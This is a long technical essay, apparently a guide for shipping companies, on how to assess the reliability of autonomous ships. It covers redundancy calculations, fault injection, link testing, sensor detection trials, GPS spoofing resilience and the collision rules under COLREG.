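The Mayflower Autonomous Ship began its second attempt to cross the Atlantic on 27 April 2022, according to New Atlas' *Mayflower autonomous ship successfully crosses Atlantic* (2022). On 6 May the team diverted it to the Azores because of a fault, which engineers there traced to an isolation switch. The ship sailed again on 20 May. Ten days later it was heading for Halifax, Nova Scotia, after the charging circuit for the generator's starter batteries developed a fault, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Diverts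 After Second Mechanical Failure* (2022). The team had also had to switch to the backup navigation computer.

The organisers said in both years that the autonomous technology was working. They also described the failed switch as inessential to autonomous operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship to Resume Trip After Brief Problem* (2022). That may be true, but its failure delayed the vessel by two weeks. A shipping company should count every fault that delays or diverts the ship, in any system. By that standard, the Mayflower had about four faults in roughly four weeks under way. Because it was a small prototype, the figure can't predict a container ship's fault rate, but it does show how much can go wrong on a voyage while the navigation software performs well.

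### Random, systematic and systemic failures

IMO wants the risk assessment to consider random, systematic and systemic hazards. The Code defines systematic and systemic failures but not random ones. Engineers generally use "random" for hardware failures that happen at an unpredictable moment through wear, corrosion or a hidden flaw. For example, a pump may fail because its bearing seizes, and fitting a new pump solves the problem.

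A systematic failure results from inadequate work processes at any stage in the system's life. If a technician enters the wrong shutdown temperature for both generators on the invented ship, both may stop on the first hot afternoon. A new generator with the same setting would stop too. The failure of the Mayflower's coupling may also have been systematic, since ProMare chose to redesign the part, which suggests that an identical replacement could have broken in the same way.

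A systemic failure arises from the structure of the system, including interactions that nobody foresaw. Suppose an autonomous ship's power controller responds to an electricity shortage by switching off the satellite terminal. The mobile link is already down, so the navigation software loses contact and starts the thrusters to hold position, which makes the shortage worse. Testing the controller and the software separately would not reveal this problem.

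Two accidents in US Navy tests off California in 2025 seem to have been systematic or systemic. On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of harbour when the uncrewed boat accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" that turned on the engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a human or a technical malfunction.

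Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted at length in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), gives a fuller account. According to Manson, an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released the lock on the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode the software had to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object, but a tow line still tied it to the support boat. The captain could not take control. Manson reports that the investigation identified the operator's mistake, which explains how the accident started. But any design has to allow for mistakes, and here one message could release the lock and activate a rule that made no sense under tow. The boats later received a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

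In July a boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix its software, a second uncrewed boat hit it in the side and vaulted over its deck. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering*, which carries a Reuters report, attributes both accidents to a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomous software. The explanation rests on one anonymous source, and the Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment. If it is right, the weak point was the connection between two companies' products, which each company can assume the other has tested.

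Newer boats may be more reliable. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) reports that the US shipbuilder HII announced that two of its uncrewed boats had completed sea trials, including tests in a degraded environment. A prospective buyer would still want to know how many hours the boats ran and what failed during the trials.

### What a second channel adds

The usual protection against random failure is redundancy, which means fitting more equipment than the ship needs so that it can keep operating if some fails. The invented ship has two navigation computers, or channels, each able to run the ship alone. Each channel fails at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, or once in 10,000 hours on average, so its probability of failing during a 5-hour passage is about 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005.

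If the channels are independent, the probability that both fail on the same passage is 0.0005 × 0.0005 = 0.00000025, or 2.5 in 10 million. The second channel apparently makes the ship 2,000 times safer in this respect.

If 5% of each channel's failures come from events that disable both channels at once, the probability of such an event on a passage is 0.05 × 0.0005 = 0.000025, or 2.5 in 100,000. Reliability engineers call these events common-cause failures, and their share of each channel's failures the beta factor. They are about 100 times as likely as both channels failing independently, so they account for nearly all the remaining risk. Losing both channels is about 20 times less likely than losing a single channel with no backup.

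| Arrangement | Probability of losing every channel on a passage | Average interval at 624 passages a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0005 | 3 years |
| Two independent channels | 0.00000025 | 6,400 years |
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 0.000025 | 64 years |
| Three channels, 5% of failures shared by all | 0.000025 | 64 years |

A third channel adds almost nothing if the same events disable all three. Halving the fraction of failures the channels share, to 2.5%, would halve the risk, so a company should usually separate its two existing channels before buying another.

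Nobody can read the 5% off a data sheet. It is a judgement about the installation, and a supplier who quotes a figure for a pair of computers on a test bench has not seen where the shipyard put them. IMO asks designers to allow for single failures and also for foreseeable events that affect several systems at the same time. The operator can go through the ship looking for what such events might be:

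| What the channels may share | What could disable both | What to ask or try |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A fault on one switchboard | Switch off each board in port and see what stops |
| Cooling | Weed or a plastic bag over one seawater inlet | Ask which machines overheat if the inlet closes, and how soon |
| Software | The same mistake in both copies | Ask which programs, libraries and settings are identical |
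| Antennas | Ice, lightning or a blow to the mast | Trace every cable from the antenna to the computer |
| Space | A fire or flood in one compartment | Mark both channels on the ship's plans |
| Maintenance | The same wrong part or setting, fitted on the same day | Ask whether different people service the two channels |

Under the Code, a ship should remain under control or enter a fallback state after a fire in any single compartment directly linked to its control. This provision is a good test of whether the designers have physically separated the channels.

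The calculations above also assume that both channels are working when the ship leaves port. A backup can fail without anyone noticing, because nothing depends on it until the main channel stops. If the company tests the backup only once a month, the ship spends 260 hours under way between tests, and on a randomly chosen passage there is about a 1.3% chance that the backup has already failed. The probability of losing both channels through independent failures then rises from 2.5 in 10 million to about 65 in 10 million. Testing both before each departure removes most of that increase. IMO also recommends an alert when the ship loses redundancy, but this helps only with faults the system can detect.

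Redundancy protects against systematic failures less than one provision in the Code implies. The provision recommends redundant subsystems to keep functions going after component failures, "including systemic or systematic failures", but a second copy of a program has the same mistakes as the first. Protection against those mistakes has to come from a different design, or from a simpler device that does less, such as a controller that can only stop the ship.

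### How much a failure-free year can show

Suppose the ship completes its first year, 3,120 hours under way, without a failure in some system. That record rules out some failure rates, but fewer than one might expect, so it isn't enough to conclude that the system is very reliable.

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). This probability is 5% when λT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. For a year with 3,120 failure-free hours, the bound is about 0.001 failures per hour. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing.

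A system with a failure rate of 0.001 per hour fails about three times in an average year, but it could just about go a year without failing. One failure-free year is therefore far too little to confirm the rate of 0.0001 that the redundancy calculation assumed. Confirming that rate takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or nearly ten years with one ship. Confirming a rate of 0.00001 takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 96 ship-years, and about 474,000 hours if one failure occurs along the way.

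Even these figures depend on several assumptions:

- The failure rate is constant. New machinery often fails early because of faults in manufacture, and old machinery fails because it wears out. A good first year is no evidence about the tenth.
- The hours resemble those in which the ship will operate. A thousand hours in calm water say little about a coupling that breaks in a heavy swell.
- The system stays the same. After a change to the software, the earlier hours may no longer count in full.
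- Somebody notices and records every failure, using a definition that the company wrote down before the trial. Otherwise the Mayflower's isolation switch could count as a failure or not, depending on who is writing the report.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, made the general case against relying on such trials in a 1993 article about systems that need extremely low failure rates. Their best-known example is civil aviation's requirement that catastrophic failures occur no more than once in a billion flying hours. By the formula above, proving that in operation would take three billion failure-free hours.

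They also note that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then watches it run for a certain time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For the invented ship, that means a 50% chance of a failure in the second year and a chance of about 0.16% on the next passage, about three times the 0.05% assumed for one channel.

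A company could already have an opinion about a system's reliability before testing it, because the supplier is competent and similar systems have worked well. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence counts, but argue that a feasible amount of testing adds so little that anyone who ends up confident of an extremely low failure rate must have been nearly that confident before testing. They do not think that good development practice, experience with earlier products or mathematical proof can justify so much confidence. This argument is strong when the required rate is one failure in a billion hours, but weaker for a cargo ship, which can often stop or anchor after a failure, and where one failure in 100,000 hours may be acceptable for an individual system.

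Fleet data can supply evidence on that scale, though not for the first buyer. Twenty ships with the same equipment and schedule would log 62,400 hours a year and reach 300,000 in under five years. Later buyers have to ask whether the other ships use the same version of the equipment, sail in comparable weather and have engineers on board. They need records of failures as well as hours, because a supplier can choose to mention only its best ships. Ramidi wants owners to use the Code's voluntary period to record communications outages, false alarms, maintenance burdens and how often people had to intervene, which would make later comparisons more useful.

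A ship's own record may add little to the evidence that its machinery is reliable. Suppose a generator model has failed 4 times in 80,000 hours on other ships, a rate of 0.00005 per hour. Adding one failure-free year on the operator's ship lowers the estimate by about 4%. Nearly all the operator's confidence comes from the other ships, so time is better spent checking whether they are comparable than running trials for another few months.

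### Why software does not fit these sums

Software doesn't wear out the way a bearing does. Given the same inputs and internal state, a program normally does the same thing every time, so a mistake in it may be harmless for years and then cause a failure whenever certain conditions occur together. Its apparent failure rate is therefore the rate at which the ship meets those conditions.

In one hypothetical failure, the navigation software on the invented ship uses a 32-bit counter to track the milliseconds since it last started. The counter runs out after 49.7 days, and the software stops. During the trial, technicians restart both computers before every passage, so the ship completes 624 passages without a fault. In the second year, the company decides that the restarts waste time and ends them. Seven weeks later, both computers stop within a second of each other because somebody had started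 them together.

The trial did not reveal the fault, and more hours of the same kind of testing would not have revealed it. The calculation for two independent channels never applied, and the 5% allowance for shared failures was far too low, because this fault affects both channels 100% of the time.

Buying the second program from another supplier helps, but the two programs may still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People tend to make mistakes in the same, harder parts of a problem.

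Failure rates can still be meaningful for software. If the tests reproduce the mix of situations that the ship will meet, including long runs without a restart, the bound of 3 divided by T still roughly holds. But it applies only to that mix, so a new route or a busier season can raise the failure rate even if the code stays the same.

For this reason the operator also needs evidence of how the supplier develops and checks the software. The Code calls for testing and assurance throughout the software's life, and its references include IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems. Following a good process makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't provide a number for the redundancy calculation.

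### Breaking things on purpose

Waiting for faults to occur is slow, so engineers also cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. This can show what the ship does when a part fails, which the calculations above assumed, but not how often the part will fail.

Before each test, the engineers write down the fault, the response they expect and the time allowed for it. Then they introduce the fault, record what happens and restore the system. Writing down the answer first matters, because almost any behaviour can look reasonable afterwards. Some tests for the invented ship might be:

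| Fault introduced | Required response | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power to the main navigation computer halfway through a turn | The backup takes over within 2 seconds and finishes the turn | The backup restarts the turn from the beginning |
| Stop the running generator | The other generator starts and the steering never loses power | The starter battery is flat |
| Freeze the wind reading at 6 metres per second | The software compares it with the ship's drift and raises an alert | The software goes on using the reading |
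| Delay the position data by 10 seconds | The software rejects the old positions | The ship steers by where it was 60 metres ago |

The last two tests are usually the most informative. A dead sensor is easy to recognise, while one that keeps sending believable but wrong values may not trigger any alarm. IMO's guidance on the verification and validation plan covers incorrect and unexpected inputs, their order and timing, and the system's reaction to faults. The plan must also ensure that the tests add no new hazards. Engineers can try most faults in a simulator, repeat some of them alongside the quay and take only a few to sea, at first with people on board. IMO does not accept simulation as a replacement for full-scale tests.

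The results affect the redundancy figures because a backup is useless if the ship does not detect that the main channel has failed. Suppose engineers inject 60 different faults into the main computer and the ship detects all of them. By the same reasoning as for failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the share of faults it would miss is about 3 in 60, or 5%. If it does miss 5%, the main computer fails undetected on 2.5 in 100,000 passages. This doubles the risk left by common-cause failures, so the ship could effectively lose both channels about once in 32 years instead of once in 64.

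Even that bound holds only if the 60 faults are a fair sample of those that will occur, but in practice they are the ones somebody thought of. The Mayflower's team had not foreseen a broken exhaust coupling, so they would probably not have included it in a test plan. Records of what broke on similar ships are a good source of further faults to inject.

### Testing the link

The link to the remote operations centre needs its own tests because much of it lies outside the company's control. For example, a telephone company can move its masts without telling the operators of ships that depend on them. The Code lists bandwidth, data integrity, reliability, resilience and latency as factors in connection quality, and recommends separate requirements for each phase of the voyage.

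Latency is the delay between sending and receiving. On the invented ship, the camera picture is 1.5 seconds old when it appears on the screen, the remote operator takes 4 seconds to react, and the command takes half a second to reach the ship. At 12 knots, the ship travels 37 metres in that time, before it begins to respond. The company should measure the whole delay, from an event in front of the camera to the rudder's movement, because suppliers tend to quote only the network delay.

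The average delay can be low even when some messages are dangerously late. If 99% of messages arrive in half a second and 1% take 8 seconds, the average is still under 0.6 seconds. The ship sends a test message every five seconds, or 3,600 on each passage, so about 36 of them will take 8 seconds. The requirement should therefore limit the longest delays, for example by stating how many messages per passage may take more than 2 seconds.

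Availability has the same weakness. A link that works 99.5% of the time is down for 90 seconds on an average five-hour passage. Those seconds may not matter if they are scattered, but if they always come together behind the same headland, every passage will break the ship's 30-second limit. Engineers should plot each interruption on a chart of the route, and repeat the measurements in heavy rain, in high waves and on summer weekends, when thousands of holidaymakers may be using the same mobile network.

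IMO recommends that the connection keep its capacity after any single failure in the system. The invented ship does not meet this recommendation, because water in the junction box on its mast can cut both links. Even after the company has moved one of the cables, the satellite link may be too slow to carry all the camera pictures. In that case, a tiny test message would still get through, so the monitoring would show a healthy connection while the remote operator watched a frozen screen. The test should disconnect each link in turn with every camera running, and check that the most urgent data are sent first. Under the Code, the concept of operations should set the order of priority.

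The engineers then cut both links and check that the ship enters the right fallback state for its location, in open water and at the entrance to the channel. They should do this without warning the remote operator, and repeat it with the link dropping out for 20 seconds every minute. These interruptions never reach the 30-second limit, but they leave the remote operator without a connection for a third of the time. A sensible limit would cover both the longest single interruption and the total over a period such as ten minutes.

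Finally, operators restore the link and check what happens to any commands sent during the outage. A network may store an order to turn to starboard and deliver it two minutes later, when a ferry is on that side. Each command should carry the time the operator sent it, so that the ship can reject old ones. The ship should also reject commands that make no sense in its present state, such as an order to start the engine while a tug is towing it.

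## Testing what the ship can detect

A ship with sound machinery and a good link to shore can still hit a boat its sensors missed. The IMO asks for "adequate" situational awareness but gives no detection ranges or success rates. The company can start by working out how far away the ship must detect another vessel.

### The range the ship needs

The range at which a ship must detect another vessel is their closing speed multiplied by the warning time the ship needs. Suppose the 12-knot example ship needs 8 minutes: one to confirm that an object is real and estimate its course, one to choose a manoeuvre, two for the remote operator to check the manoeuvre and step in if necessary, and four to turn and get clear. If it meets a 20-knot ship head-on, they close at 32 knots, so it must detect the other ship at 32 × 8/60, or about 4.3 nautical miles.

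| Encounter | Closing speed (knots) | Range needed (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 20-knot ship, head-on | 32 | 4.3 |
| 25-knot ferry, crossing at right angles | 28 | 3.7 |
| 3-knot kayak, head-on | 15 | 2.0 |
| Boat at anchor | 12 | 1.6 |
| 20-knot ship, overtaking from astern | 8 | 1.1 |

A vessel on a collision course at a steady speed stays on the same bearing. The ferry in the table would be 64 degrees off the bow for the whole eight minutes, so a camera that covers only 30 degrees on either side would never show it.

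The kayak example reveals a mistake in the ship's operational envelope, which allows the ship to sail when visibility is one mile. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast against the horizon. An object twice as far away keeps 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, which no ordinary camera can detect. If the ship can detect kayaks only within one mile and needs eight minutes of warning, the closing speed can be at most 7.5 knots and the ship's own speed at most 4.5. The company can accept that speed, raise the minimum visibility, or show that another sensor detects kayaks at two miles in fog. A slower ship may also need less than eight minutes, but the company would have to demonstrate that too.

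### What each sensor can miss

*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the sensors that autonomous vessels carry. Unlike the others, the automatic identification system (AIS) depends on other vessels broadcasting their identity, position, course and speed by radio. The table below draws mainly on its comparison.

| Sensor | What it does well | What it can miss, and why |
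|---|---|---|
| X-band radar | Detects vessels at long range and picks out small ones better than S-band | Small boats among the echoes from waves; rain and snow weaken the signal |
| S-band radar | Works at long range in bad weather | Small boats, because its picture is coarser |
| Visible-light camera | Shows what kind of vessel it is | Anything hidden by darkness, fog, rain or glare |
| Thermal infrared camera | Shows vessels and people at night | Objects against a hot background or in heavy rain |
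| Lidar (ranging by laser) | Measures shapes precisely at short range | Anything far away; rain, fog and reflections from the water interfere |
| AIS | Gives identity and movement in almost any weather | Vessels that don't carry it or have switched it off |
| Satellite positioning | Gives the ship's own position | All other vessels; interference can block or falsify it |

Lidar is the easiest sensor to rule out for collision avoidance. Its usual working range is 100 to 200 metres (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *NavEYE*), and the example ship covers 200 metres in 32 seconds. Lidar is more useful for berthing.

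Radar reaches far enough but has limited resolution. A beam one degree wide spreads to nearly 140 metres at 4.3 nautical miles, so two boats side by side may appear as one. AIS leaves out many small craft. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021) lists the vessels that must carry it: those above 300 tonnes on international voyages, cargo ships above 500 tonnes and all passenger ships.

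A camera's resolution limits how far away it can detect small craft. NavEYE, a detection system that its developers tested near Zhoushan in China, uses a camera that covers 63 degrees in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. At two nautical miles, a five-metre kayak would be about two pixels wide if it were side-on and less than one if it were heading straight for the ship. The side-on kayak would not be eight pixels wide until it was about half a mile away, two minutes before a collision. A longer lens solves this but narrows the view to about 18 degrees, so the ship would need some 20 cameras to cover the full circle.

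### Combining the sensors

Fusion merges several sensors' reports of one object into a single track, a running estimate of the object's position, course and speed. NavEYE does this in three steps.

The software first compares each AIS report with each radar target. It divides the differences in position, speed and course by the typical error in each, then combines them into one score. Suppose the typical errors are 100 metres, 1 knot and 10 degrees. A radar target that differs from an AIS report by 150 metres, 1 knot and 10 degrees scores √(1.5² + 1² + 1²), or about 2.1. NavEYE rejects any pair that scores above 3 and matches the rest so that the total score is as low as possible.

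The software then averages the two positions in each pair, weighting them by accuracy. If the AIS error is 10 metres and the radar error is 30, AIS gets 900/(900 + 100), or 90% of the weight. Radar errors grow with distance, so AIS counts for more when the other vessel is far away. Finally, the software matches each track to an object in the camera picture by bearing and by height in the picture, since nearer boats appear lower.

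Liu and colleagues report that, in the last step, NavEYE linked 97% of objects correctly in open water, 80% in ports and anchorages, and 75% in narrow channels. A simpler method that used only bearings linked 76% correctly in open water and 13% in narrow channels, where vessels often line up behind one another. A wrong link can give a yacht the identity and speed of the ferry behind it.

Fusion can also discard a correct detection. Software that treats an object as real only when two sensors report it will ignore a kayak that appears on the thermal camera alone. The company should ask what the software does with an object that only one sensor detects, and then test it with one.

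### Measures to demand

Suppose a ship meets 1,000 vessels in a trial and detects 984 of them. The supplier could advertise a detection rate of 98.4%, but the ship might have detected 898 of 900 large ships, 76 of 80 yachts and only 10 of 20 kayaks.

Published scores have the same problem. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which software had to outline everything in pictures taken from small uncrewed vessels. The winning entry scored 54 out of 100 on average, with 96 for water, sky and fixed obstacles but only 38 for boats, buoys, swimmers and other objects that move or float. Detection rates were lowest for the smallest obstacles, which were also the most numerous.

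Size is not always a good guide to difficulty, however. In *MMUSV-Sim* (2026), a simulation of small uncrewed vessels with lidar, ships at least 100 metres long were the hardest to detect correctly, since a vessel that can see only part of the hull has trouble working out where the rest of it is. The company should therefore ask for separate results for every type of object. Its requirements might look like this, with all figures assumed:

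| Measure | Possible requirement | A less useful figure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by range and object | The ship detects 99% of kayaks before they come within 2 miles | One average for all objects |
| False alarms | No more than one false track per passage | A false-alarm rate from a different sensitivity setting |
| Track loss | No track within 2 miles disappears for more than 10 seconds | The percentage of time with a track |
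| Position, course and speed error | 95% of course estimates are within 3 degrees | The average position error |
| Calibrated uncertainty | About 90% of the objects reported with 90% confidence are real | The confidence figures alone |

Operators need to judge the detection rate and the false alarm rate together, because a supplier can improve either by making the other worse. At its most sensitive setting, the software may detect every kayak but also mistake hundreds of wave crests for boats.

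Collision avoidance depends on predicting where the other vessel will be, and a small course error leads to a growing error in predicted position. In the NavEYE trial, the best method had an average course error of almost 10 degrees for the one ferry that carried a separate position logger. An error of that size would put a 20-knot ship about 850 metres from its predicted position after eight minutes.

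Calibration is easy to check if the software logs its confidence. Testers collect, say, 200 objects that it reported with 90% confidence and count how many were real. If only 140 were, the software was overconfident, and any rule that relies on its confidence will make the ship respond to too many false objects. Testers can check positions the same way, by counting how often the true position was inside the area that the software reported with 95% confidence.

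The choice of measure can even change which system looks best. Kiefer and colleagues also ran a contest in which systems had to find buoys and match them to a chart. The winner missed 31% of the buoys and the runner-up 24%, but the winner scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms and drew its boxes around the buoys more accurately. A shipping company might reasonably prefer the runner-up because it missed fewer buoys.

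### How many trials it takes

Trials without a miss support a claim the same way hours without a failure do. If a ship detects kayaks with probability p, it detects n in a row with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99, pⁿ first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 independent trials without a miss show a detection probability of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

That covers one kind of object in one set of conditions. With 5 bands of visibility, 4 sea states and 6 types of object, there are 120 combinations, which require 35,880 trials. At 20 minutes each, they would take nearly 500 days of testing around the clock.

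Even a ship with a true detection rate of 99.9% in every combination would have only about a 74% chance of getting through each set of 299 trials without a miss, so on average it would fail in about 31 of the 120 combinations. The plan should therefore set out in advance what happens after a miss. Supporting the same claim takes 473 trials if one miss is allowed and 628 if two are. If testers instead keep adding trials until the result looks good, they can no longer have 95% confidence in it.

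The trials also have to be independent. A camera that films one kayak for 12 seconds at 25 pictures a second produces 300 pictures, but only one trial. If the kayak is the same colour as the water, the software may miss it in all 300, so operators cannot convert a score per picture into the chance of detecting a boat during an encounter.

Testers can reduce the number of trials in several ways, each of which rests on an assumption:

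| Shortcut | Trials | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Draw encounters at random from the expected traffic | 299 | An average of 99% is enough, and the expected mix is right |
| Test each object only in the worst visibility and roughest sea | 1,794 | Detection never gets worse when conditions improve |
| Require 95% detection in each combination instead of 99% | 7,080 | Missing one object in 20 is tolerable |
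| Choose 30 combinations that include every pair of conditions | 8,970 | No failure needs three particular conditions at once |
| Run most trials in a simulator | Depends on the checks at sea | Simulated weather and boats affect the sensors as real ones do |

Testing a ship only in the worst conditions often doesn't show whether it can detect objects in milder ones. Low sun on a clear day can blind a camera that works well under cloud, and a calm, hot day may leave a thermal camera with little contrast between a boat and its surroundings.

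Simulation can produce thousands of foggy encounters from clear pictures. A standard formula, given in the review of restricted visibility by Liu and colleagues, mixes the light from each object with the light scattered by the fog, and reduces the object's share as the fog thickens. This method is cheap, but it does not reproduce water droplets on the lens or the ship's rolling. Testers should record in real fog, simulate fog of the same density, and compare how often the software misses the same kinds of boat in each.

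A company will probably have to combine these methods. It makes sense to run most of the real trials with small open boats in poor but permitted visibility, where a miss is likely and deadly. The company can rely more on simulation for large ships, which radar and AIS also detect. It will then have much stronger evidence for some combinations of vessel and conditions than for others, and its approval should reflect this.

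### Whether good results carry over to other waters

NavEYE's developers tested it on 135 minutes of recordings from a voyage near Zhoushan. An object detector trained on general photographs scored 58% on a standard measure that combines misses and false alarms. The measure counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the real object enough. After further training on pictures of ships, the same detector scored 91%, and a version that used larger pictures scored 94%.

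The jump from 58% to 91% shows how much detection depends on the training pictures. It is unclear whether the detector would score 91% in the Baltic. The developers also chose different matching settings for open water, channels and ports, and used all the pictures for testing, so the settings may suit these waters better than others.

In another contest run by Kiefer and colleagues, software had to find vessels and navigational objects in thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters. The best entry scored 83% on the same measure but took about 100 seconds per image. In that time, the example ship would travel more than 600 metres. The third-placed entry scored 81% and processed 1.5 images a second, fast enough to be useful. The organisers' own simpler detector was much faster and scored 63%.

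The winning team had also trained its software on the 381 test pictures, though without the correct answers. The software on a ship entering new waters will not have been trained on pictures of those waters. The organisers report a single score for all three countries combined, which does not show whether software trained on Dutch pictures would work off Scotland.

The company can find out by testing on its own route. The crewed ship in the earlier example sailed the route for three months while its engineers logged repairs. That ship could carry the autonomous ship's sensors on the same 156 passages. The supplier should freeze the software beforehand and have no access to the recordings until the company has scored them.

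The list of vessels actually present must come from a source other than the sensors under test, because a boat they all missed will not appear in their records. Lookouts can provide part of the list, and hired kayaks and fishing boats with position loggers provide a more exact record. Suppose the supplier claims that the ship detects 97% of yachts, but it detects 88 out of 100 on the company's route. The true rate on that route is probably between 80% and 94%, so the supplier's figure does not apply there.

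### False satellite positions

Attackers can interfere with satellite positioning by jamming, which drowns the signals in noise, or by spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that attackers often combine the two. They first jam the receiver so that it loses the real satellites, and when it searches for new signals, it locks on to the stronger false ones. Faragher attributes two groundings and a collision in 2025 to interference. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* describes how the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its displayed position had jumped hundreds of miles.

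These attacks are most common near wars. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that one shipping intelligence firm counted more than 1,100 affected ships in the Gulf region on 28 February 2026. But interference also happens elsewhere. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes how seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach on the night of 29 January reported losing GPS within an hour. AIS showed a large container ship moving at more than 100 knots. All the affected ships reached port safely in clear weather, and the likely cause was a GPS test, according to the minutes of the local harbour safety committee.

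A slow drift in a ship's reported position is more dangerous than an implausible reading, such as a speed of 100 knots, which software can easily reject. Suppose a false signal moves the example ship's apparent position sideways by 0.2 metres a second while it is in the dredged channel. The software steers the other way to compensate, and the ship uses up its 92 metres of spare water in under eight minutes, before it can finish the ten-minute passage.

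The same interference can corrupt AIS, because other vessels broadcast the positions that their own receivers calculate. In the earlier fusion example, an AIS position that was wrong by 250 metres would still score only 2.5 if speed and course agreed. The software would accept it, give it 90% of the weight and move the track 225 metres away from the real vessel, even though radar had the position nearly right.

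The ship therefore needs ways to check its position without satellites. It can compare the depth under the keel with the chart, measure radar distances to fixed marks on shore, and use its compass and speed log to estimate how far it has travelled. Transmitting false signals at sea would endanger other ships, so engineers should feed false positions directly into the navigation computers. They should simulate a sudden jump, a slow drift and a complete loss of signal, with both receivers affected at once.

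They should repeat these tests while the ship is in its fallback state. The example ship's fallback in open water is to hold position, which it cannot do if it cannot determine its location. Lloyd's List Intelligence, which Hunt cites, found that interference in the Gulf typically lasted three to four hours, long enough for a ship to drift far. The company may need a different fallback for this case, such as anchoring.

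### Recognising that the sensors are out of their depth

The simplest monitor of a system's design domain measures operating conditions and compares them with the domain's limits. It misses any condition that nobody thought to measure, such as salt on a camera window.

A better monitor also checks whether the sensors are finding what they should. The chart shows where the buoys are, and radar and AIS show where the larger ships are. Suppose the cameras normally find 95% of the buoys within a mile, but have just missed three out of four. If each miss is independent, cameras working normally would miss at least that many about 1 time in 2,000, so they have probably left their domain, even if the visibility sensor reads clear. This method works poorly in empty water because it needs known objects nearby. It can also falsely reassure operators, since cameras may still find ships and buoys after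 they stop finding kayaks.

Some monitors compare each new picture with those used to train the software, and raise an alert if it looks unfamiliar. They can raise alerts over harmless pictures, and may raise none when a familiar-looking picture contains a boat that the software cannot detect.

Testers should measure how often the monitor misses conditions beyond the ship's limits, how often it raises false alarms, and how long it takes to react. They can take the ship, with people on board, into fog or darkness beyond its limits and record when the alert comes. The monitor has to detect 59 such cases in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 95% of them. If it takes two minutes to react, a ship moving at 12 knots travels about 740 metres in those conditions before the alert.

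False alarms can make the monitor useless. Suppose it checks the conditions once a minute and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. It would then raise 0.3 false alarms per passage, or 187 a year. If the ship really leaves its design domain on 10 passages a year, only about one alert in 20 is genuine, and the remote operator will soon learn to assume that alerts are false.

The most revealing test is to take every boat that the ship failed to detect in time and check whether the monitor had already raised an alert. The limits on visibility and waves are only a rough guide to when the sensors will work, so a monitor can apply them perfectly and still give no alert when the sensors fail. If the ship missed 40 boats and the monitor gave warning before 34 of them, the company should study the other six, because in each case the ship was heading towards a boat it had not detected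 and the remote operator had no reason to look.

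## Testing collision avoidance against the rules of navigation

Once a ship has detected another vessel, its software has to work out which of them should give way and what manoeuvre to make. The rules for this are in COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, and IMO expects autonomous ships to comply with them. COLREG was written for human navigators and includes very few numbers, so a company has to define compliance before it can test the software for it.

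### The rules that matter most

The vessel that has to keep clear is the give-way vessel, and the other is the stand-on vessel. In brief, these rules matter most for collision avoidance:

| Rule | What a ship has to do |
|---|---|
| 2 | Take the precautions that ordinary seamanship requires, and depart from the rules if this is necessary to avoid immediate danger |
| 5 | Keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other suitable means |
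| 6 | Keep to a speed at which it can avoid a collision and stop in time |
| 7 | Judge the risk of collision by all suitable means, and assume there is a risk if in doubt |
| 8 | Act in ample time, make changes that others will readily notice, and pass at a safe distance |
| 13 | Keep out of the way of a vessel it is overtaking |
| 14 | Turn to starboard (right) when it meets another power-driven vessel head-on |
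| 15 | Give way to a power-driven vessel crossing from starboard, and avoid passing ahead of it |
| 16 | As the give-way vessel, act early and substantially |
| 17 | As the stand-on vessel, hold course and speed, but act if the other vessel fails to give way |
| 18 | Under power, keep out of the way of vessels that are fishing, sailing or unable to manoeuvre normally |
| 19 | In poor visibility, adapt its speed and avoid vessels that it has detected only by radar |

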